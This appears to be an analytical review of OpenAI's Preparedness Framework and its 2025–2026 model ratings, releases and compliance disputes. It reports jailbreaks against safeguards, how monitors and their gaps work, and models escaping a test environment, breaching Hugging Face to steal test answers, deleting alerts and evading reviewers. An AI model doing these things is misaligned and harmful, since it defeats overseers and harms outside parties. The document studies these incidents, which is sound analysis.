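For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the model to help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each argument needs different evidence. Testers might measure how many accounts they can open without detection, or how long OpenAI takes to block a known jailbreak. This is an improvement on 2023, when a retest could not measure the effect of restricting access.

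For misalignment there are five possible arguments. OpenAI can try to show that:

- the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone;
- its values are sound;
- it follows instructions reliably;
- people and other AI systems will catch harmful actions;
- the model lacks the access it would need to do harm.

One argument can be enough for a given route to harm. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but found these approaches "quite concerning/inadequate". He doubted that behavioural tests can give strong evidence about a model's values, because a model could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely afterwards. Access restrictions are less exposed to this problem because they do not depend on the model's intentions, but they must still withstand a model that is good at hacking.

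OpenAI also promised to publish more than in 2023. For major releases, it committed to disclosing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category, its reasons for releasing the model, and the safeguards on any model beyond High. It can redact these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect its intellectual property.

Other changes weakened the checks on OpenAI, and its change log leaves several of them out. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it. A reader comparing the full texts will find these differences:

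- In 2023 OpenAI promised independent audits of its scores. In 2025 it promised outside evaluations only if it decides that a release warrants them, and if they are available and feasible.
- In 2023 it planned to test copies fine-tuned for particular misuses. It now tests a version that rarely refuses, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when it would fine-tune. That suits a model customers reach through OpenAI's servers, but it may underestimate what a thief could do with stolen weights.
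- The leadership no longer has to consult the board when it appoints the Safety Advisory Group.
- The monthly report to the board has gone.

### Why OpenAI dropped low and medium

OpenAI said it removed the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. It added in its announcement that the remaining thresholds correspond to specific commitments. A model's move from low to medium, as rated before safeguards, had indeed never triggered a limit or a security requirement.

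However, a model rated high could be released only if safeguards lowered its rating to medium. OpenAI could drop the medium level only because it had also changed this release rule.

Mowshowitz missed the lower levels for a different reason. They had helped him compare models and think about how dangerous a model rated Medium was. The system cards of early 2025 had also let outsiders follow models as they moved from Low to Medium. Under version 2, a model far below High and one just below it get the same rating, so readers have to look at the test results to tell them apart.

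### Lowering safeguards after a rival's release

In a new section on "marginal risk", OpenAI considered what it would do if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that category. It must meet three conditions:

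1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Mowshowitz thought the clause made sense and particularly liked the public acknowledgement. But he thought a company could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially if the rival's model was much weaker. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable and that its protections included everything the rival had and more. Otherwise, two companies could each claim the other was reckless.

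The clause also mentions Critical systems and is not limited to release, so on a plain reading OpenAI could use it to lower the safeguards it requires while developing a Critical model. That makes little sense, because a rival's careless release does not make it safer for OpenAI to train a model that might escape or be stolen. Applying such a clause only to release would avoid the problem.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it makes the ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this step, so anyone checking whether competition influenced a release would need to read the reasoning in the Safeguards Report as well as look for a public announcement.

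### One model under both versions

A hypothetical model has three dangerous abilities. It can carry out entire attacks on well-defended networks if a person supplies a detailed plan. It can copy its own weights off OpenAI's servers through a known flaw that staff have not fixed. It can also change minds about as well as the "country-wide change agent" in OpenAI's 2023 definition of high persuasion.

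| Ability | Result under the 2023 rule | Result under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out attacks from a detailed plan | High: no release until safeguards bring the score to medium | High: release with sufficient safeguards against misuse; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Copies its own weights through a known flaw | Critical: no further capability work until safeguards bring the score to high, unless OpenAI can assure itself that the work is safe | No level, so no halt |
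| Changes minds on a national scale | High: no release until safeguards bring the score to medium | Outside the framework |

Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI has to pause the model's training. The quickest remedy is probably to fix the flaw, since the definition refers to a model that can escape "under current prevailing security". Training can then resume, but OpenAI cannot release the model until safeguards reduce both the hacking risk and the persuasion risk to medium.

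Under version 2, training continues throughout. The security controls for a High model should still lead OpenAI to fix the flaw, but the framework does not require OpenAI to pause training until then. Release depends on the safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI handles persuasion under its usage policies.

Now suppose the repair works and further training makes the model better at hacking. Without human help, it builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems. It still cannot do so for all software, and it needs a person to plan an entire attack. This time version 2 is stricter, because it classifies the model as Critical and requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified a Critical standard. Under a literal reading of the 2023 rule, the model is only high, so OpenAI can continue to improve it.

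### Does the revision commit OpenAI to anything?

Stein-Perlman considered version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. He thought OpenAI had a clearer idea of how tests and safeguards fit together. His main complaint was that OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that the safeguards would work, so he did not regard the framework as much of a commitment. The complaint is justified, because OpenAI gave no figure or other test for deciding whether the risk was small enough. Two reviewers could agree, for example, that testers had broken a safeguard once in a thousand attempts and still disagree about whether that risk was acceptable.

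OpenAI had good reason not to set a single level of confidence for every model. The right level could depend on the release, and the company called its examples of safeguards illustrative and wrote that many of the techniques needed further research. But it could still have committed to setting a target for each model before seeing the results. It came close by promising to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, though it did not promise to publish those thresholds or to withhold a model that missed one.

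In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied affordance analysis, which studies what an object or policy lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it. They classified parts of the framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and concluded that the framework demands nothing. They also compared its scope with MIT's AI Risk Repository, which groups risks into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI prioritized evaluations in only three of them.

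Part of this conclusion follows from the method Coggins and colleagues use. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file. Any voluntary policy would fail that test, however precise its wording. OpenAI also keeps the scope narrow deliberately, reserving the framework for the most severe harms and handling others elsewhere.

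Their findings about OpenAI's leadership are more useful because they rest on specific passages. The leadership decides on resources and can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and it keeps its 2023 powers to appoint the group and to act without it. OpenAI explains that the group should not be able to "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The board can still reverse the leadership's decisions. Mowshowitz was not reassured by this and concluded that the decision was the chief executive's alone.

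Coggins and colleagues also argued that dropping the lower levels encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. They gave the example of o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium in biology and persuasion. But this example combines ratings from the 2023 levels with the 2025 definition of severe harm. In 2023, a medium rating in biology meant that a model could help people who were already experts, so OpenAI considered the added risk limited. The 2023 rule also already allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium.

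### The Frontier Governance Framework and the current version

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document has three tiers of risk. For cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI reused the 2025 definitions of High and Critical almost word for word in Tiers 2 and 3. The document also covers much smaller disasters, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It brings back persuasion as "harmful manipulation", but without tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Loss of control is a separate category with three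 tiers. In the highest tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring so well that OpenAI cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

The April 2025 revision no longer sets a higher risk limit for development than for release. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development, internal use and release. This implies that a model with an unacceptable risk should not get approval for further development, but OpenAI states the prohibition only for deployment, and no tier triggers an automatic halt.

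This difference could matter legally because OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under Senate Bill 53. The instruction to halt at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A California official checking OpenAI's compliance would therefore probably begin with the question of acceptable risk, and might have no clear basis for enforcing the halt.

The newer document adds two useful practices. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

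In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. The April 2025 version was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model Critical (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)), but it had not published a newer version by early December 2026. Its November statement on managing frontier risk is not a revision of the framework.

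## Releasing models rated High under the revised framework

OpenAI first rated a model High in July 2025, three months after it revised the framework. It released that model with added safeguards, as it did every other model it is known to have rated High before Astra, which reached Critical in September 2026.

| Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
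| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Below High, even after fine-tuning for misuse | Below High, even after fine-tuning for misuse |
| GPT-5's thinking model, August 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High | High |
| Updated versions of Sol and Luna, August 2026 | High | High |

### ChatGPT agent: the first High rating in biology

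ChatGPT agent carries out long tasks by searching the web, operating a browser and running code. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. Earlier models were already close to that threshold, and OpenAI thought several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

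The test results were mixed. The agent beat earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory procedures but scored below the median scientist's 42%. It did no better than its predecessors on a virology test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a clearer gain on ten very hard questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven other experts also saw substantial potential to help users, but warned that the model's mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

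The rating required security controls and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to give no help with biological weapons and no detailed help with research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier also checked all traffic and passed anything about biology to a second model, which could block it. On a deliberately difficult test set, this second model caught 84% of the dangerous content. OpenAI also banned users who sought such material. It argued that an attacker would have to keep asking questions for weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to notice.

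Several outside groups tried to break these safeguards:

- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.
- FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the defences leaned heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, but still found the agent more resistant than comparable models.
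- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access.

OpenAI then tested whether the finished product helped novices. People without a background in biosafety answered questions about producing anthrax and the poison abrin, once with ordinary search and once with the agent. With the agent, the average score rose from 45% to 51% on abrin and fell from 38% to 37% on anthrax. OpenAI found this reassuring, but it had designed the study to detect only a large effect. The participants also used a version with safeguards, so their scores are weak evidence about what the model could do without those safeguards.

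NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing a High rating without definitive evidence. The praise is fair, since the rating obliged OpenAI to build and run these defences. But the revision had also made caution easier, since a High rating no longer blocked a release by itself. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's thinking model a few weeks later.

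### gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could build

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss under a licence that lets anyone alter them. OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access after the release, so it needed to know what an attacker could make the models do by altering them. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach High in any category as built. OpenAI then made dangerous versions of it for internal testing.

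Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiment. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding the answers its trainers want. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in two fields:

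- **Biology.** The model learned to use a web browser while answering expert questions. It also practised finding errors that o3 had inserted into published laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown this to be its weakest skill.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. It could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions.

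They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The training made the biology version much more useful to an attacker. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by three to five points.

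The cybersecurity version barely improved. It stayed three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking; for example, it wasted time on slow commands and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

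METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method for OpenAI. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test based on procedures not available online. An appendix to the card lists the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt.

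The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, so the framework did not require High safeguards for the release. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the altered version, and it therefore judged the added danger to be small.

The experiment was a much better guide to the worst case than a test of whether the released model refuses harmful requests. Its weak point is the comparison with o3. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, partly because of a modest improvement over its previous models. An altered gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 in outside tests was therefore not far below the threshold. If OpenAI had underestimated the model, it could not reverse the release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge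 that better data and tools might have produced a more capable model, but they used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data, a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut. They also warned against judging each open-weight release only by how much it adds to existing models, because a series of small steps could eventually reach High or Critical.

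### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's coding models remained below High in cybersecurity throughout 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI used three tests, each with its own threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 90% against 87% on finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications. The gap was much larger on attacks against simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to reach the alert system and delete the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible and fixed the flaw.

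GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks used in testing are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Sam Altman was less careful in public, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

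The outside results were also inconclusive. Irregular, a security company, measured an average success rate of 86% on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it found no improvement in discovering and exploiting flaws, and the model solved none of its more realistic, multi-stage scenarios. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software.

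The safeguards resembled those for biology, with training to refuse harmful requests, a two-stage monitor and penalties for suspicious accounts. Logged-in users got the advanced hacking abilities by default. Those who used them often for high-risk work had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

These safeguards had known weaknesses at release. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when each could be tried up to 200 times. Testers working for OpenAI found another six complete universal jailbreaks in the monitor, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" for the release and promised to fix them later. It reasoned that the monitor was only one layer of protection and that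 OpenAI could still detect and ban people who got past it.

OpenAI had reported patching all seven jailbreaks that the institute found in ChatGPT agent. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework doesn't define that standard, so it permits both decisions. A reviewer can establish that OpenAI applied the limit to GPT-5.3-Codex, but not that it applied the same standard as it did to ChatGPT agent.

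### The dispute over internal use

A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, for five months. But the monitoring checked actions asynchronously, too late to stop them, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

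Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating California's Senate Bill 53. The group reads the requirement as applying to every model rated High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when such a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. In a note added to the system card, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no robust test for this ability.

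Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, because the requirements for High cybersecurity do not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's separate table of potential responses, which does mention autonomy. It also makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plan is less likely to succeed at escaping or sabotaging research. But OpenAI published this reading on the day it released the first model to which the requirement applied.

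The system card also contains evidence against OpenAI's factual claim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Neither observation proves that the model could have carried out a long sabotage campaign, but they make it hard to be confident that it couldn't.

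California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint. OpenAI has not yet published the clearer wording it promised.

### GPT-5.6 and the breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It said that the US government had requested this and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The card's introduction no longer includes the caveat about lacking definitive evidence, but it also does not state that OpenAI had established the rating.

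OpenAI concluded that the models had not reached Critical in cybersecurity, which was now a harder question than whether they had reached High. Sol, the most capable model, and Terra, a cheaper one, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but in tests they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

OpenAI made its safeguards stricter by adding classifiers that read Sol's and Terra's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. It reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also caused some problems for legitimate users. It also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

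The non-profit SecureBio also tested the model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol without its outer safeguards occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's pandemic potential.

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. They had used a zero-day exploit to reach the internet and had then broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. This casts doubt on OpenAI's finding that Sol could not complete such attacks alone, although the unreleased model may have done the decisive work. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

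The breach also revived the February complaint. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that even OpenAI's reading now required misalignment safeguards, because the models had reportedly acted alone for days. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached Critical, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. The breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

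### Did the deployment limit ever stop a release?

There is no public evidence that a High rating stopped OpenAI from releasing a model before Astra. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6's general release until after the limited preview, but it attributed the delay to the government's request. However, system cards would not reveal a model that OpenAI had withheld.

The limit changed how OpenAI released its models. High ratings led it to monitor conversations, ban accounts and reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. They also meant that there were safeguards outside testers could try to break before launch. The limit came closest to preventing a release with gpt-oss, because a High finding would have required safeguards that OpenAI could not maintain on other people's computers.

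High ratings soon became routine. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the default model for free ChatGPT users as part of a release it treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

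## Astra, the first model to reach the development limit

By August 2026, High ratings had become routine, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. When a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

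### From the Hugging Face breach to the release

The July breach of Hugging Face had already interrupted OpenAI's research. OpenAI said Astra took no part in the breach. The models involved were taking a hacking test inside the company. Such a test is neither a release nor training, so it is unclear whether either of the framework's limits applied. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It covered staff use of the models and the most advanced training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work, but not all other runs in which a model could use tools.

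After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters when they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

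OpenAI's explanation of this pause changed slightly. On 18 August it cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, after the breach to harden its systems. OpenAI gave no start or end date in either account, so some or all of the two-week pause may have come before it knew that Astra might be Critical. Those dates are needed to judge whether the pause counts as compliance with the development limit.

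OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. The next day it announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

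By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of other tasks were still waiting. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the new environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI described the larger runs it had held back as training for future versions of Astra, so this run was probably meant for a successor rather than the version it was about to release.

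On 1 September, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was OpenAI's most striking test result, but also one of its least reliable. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to build a working attack on the unfixed version. It gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

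OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

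Astra also beat Sol on tests of other skills. The last two tests in the table come from the security company Irregular.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
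| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with many steps, at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's expert assessments are closer to the Critical definition, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are helper copies that work in parallel. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

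In the first assessment, Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the second assessment, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

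These results are serious, but they cover only two targets, and the definition requires "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Different test conditions may partly explain the disagreement, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular did not let its test systems reach the public internet.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, although it could have used Irregular's findings to argue for a High rating. This was firmer than the "cannot rule out" wording it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating. OpenAI did not say which half of the definition Astra met, though its plain-language summary resembles the first half, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

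Astra reached the development limit only in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, where it did not cross the threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for Critical, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI identified two dangers: people could misuse Astra, and Astra could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. It recognised that the second danger exists during development as well as after release. The table gives the results of its main tests of Astra's behaviour without the outer safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products.

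| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target instead of solving the assigned task | about 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round other warnings and access barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

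OpenAI compared refusals using attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, which somewhat favours Astra. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement did not come only from training against the same attacker. About one attack in twelve still succeeded against the model itself.

The planted targets, or honeypots, test for the behaviour that led to the July breach. OpenAI chose the hardest problems from the hacking test involved in that incident and placed an easier target in the surrounding system. A model could get an answer by attacking this easier target, although nobody had asked it to. Astra never tried to attack it, and solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

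Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress the limits of these tests. In the revised card, OpenAI notes that the honeypot result comes from only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The 19% result on warnings and access barriers supports this caution, although that test mostly covers low-stakes situations.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed.

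Much of the protection against misuse of Astra depends on who the user is. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It therefore has to keep out attackers who pose as defenders or steal a defender's account.

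Four private companies tried to break the complete set of safeguards before the release. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

OpenAI's internal monitoring system uses small detectors to check a model's internal activity continuously and sends anything suspicious to slower, more powerful reviewers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it checks.

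OpenAI extended a similar system to customers who use Astra with tools. The system can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Whether it kept this commitment depends on when the obligation began, whether the pause counted as a halt, and whether OpenAI had specified those safeguards and controls.

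Read most literally, the obligation began on 1 September, when OpenAI announced the rating. By then OpenAI had already restarted its largest run, and it did not announce a new halt. But OpenAI had previously treated a model as having reached High when it could not rule this out. If it did the same for Critical, the obligation began on 6 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The earlier date makes more sense, because a developer could otherwise keep training a suspected Critical model until it confirmed the suspicion.

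OpenAI's pause from that date was only partial. Its announcement of 7 August describes the new controls as a way for "further development of this model" to happen safely. By 18 August, some of Astra's training had moved to the new environments, while OpenAI was still holding back other work.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the Critical standard. If so, the obligation to halt ended almost as soon as it began, and OpenAI could continue any work that met the controls, provided that those controls sufficiently minimised the risk.

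This defence fits how OpenAI divided its work into tasks that met the controls and tasks that did not. However, OpenAI never identified the controls as its Critical standard. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, and some Astra training was under way before it finished putting them in place. It also wrote that it was still gathering evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run.

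The closest thing to a published standard is a short passage in the announcement of 1 September. OpenAI wrote that safeguards at this level must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model. OpenAI gave no measure of success for these aims, which it published four days after restarting the largest run.

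OpenAI may have a more precise standard that it has not published. The framework does not require it to do so, and the system card mentions an internal Safeguards Report containing details that could help attackers. But OpenAI describes that report as the basis for its decision to release Astra, and did not mention a similar review when it announced the restart of training. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it, and has not shown that it specified a Critical standard before work continued.

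OpenAI treated Astra's largest training run much more strictly. It held the run back and restarted it only after setting new safety and security requirements and putting them in place. It did not do the same for all of Astra's training, which is the main ground for dispute.

A complete halt would also have stopped any further training to make Astra refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions.

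### The update that never came

OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the 2025 text. Because OpenAI had not promised an update, the lack of one is not a clear breach. The framework also provides for a review at least once a year, but OpenAI could have carried out a review without changing the framework. An update would have been the obvious place to specify the safeguards for Critical models. Without one, OpenAI had to develop those safeguards in August while it was already working with the model.

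### What the 2023 rule would have required

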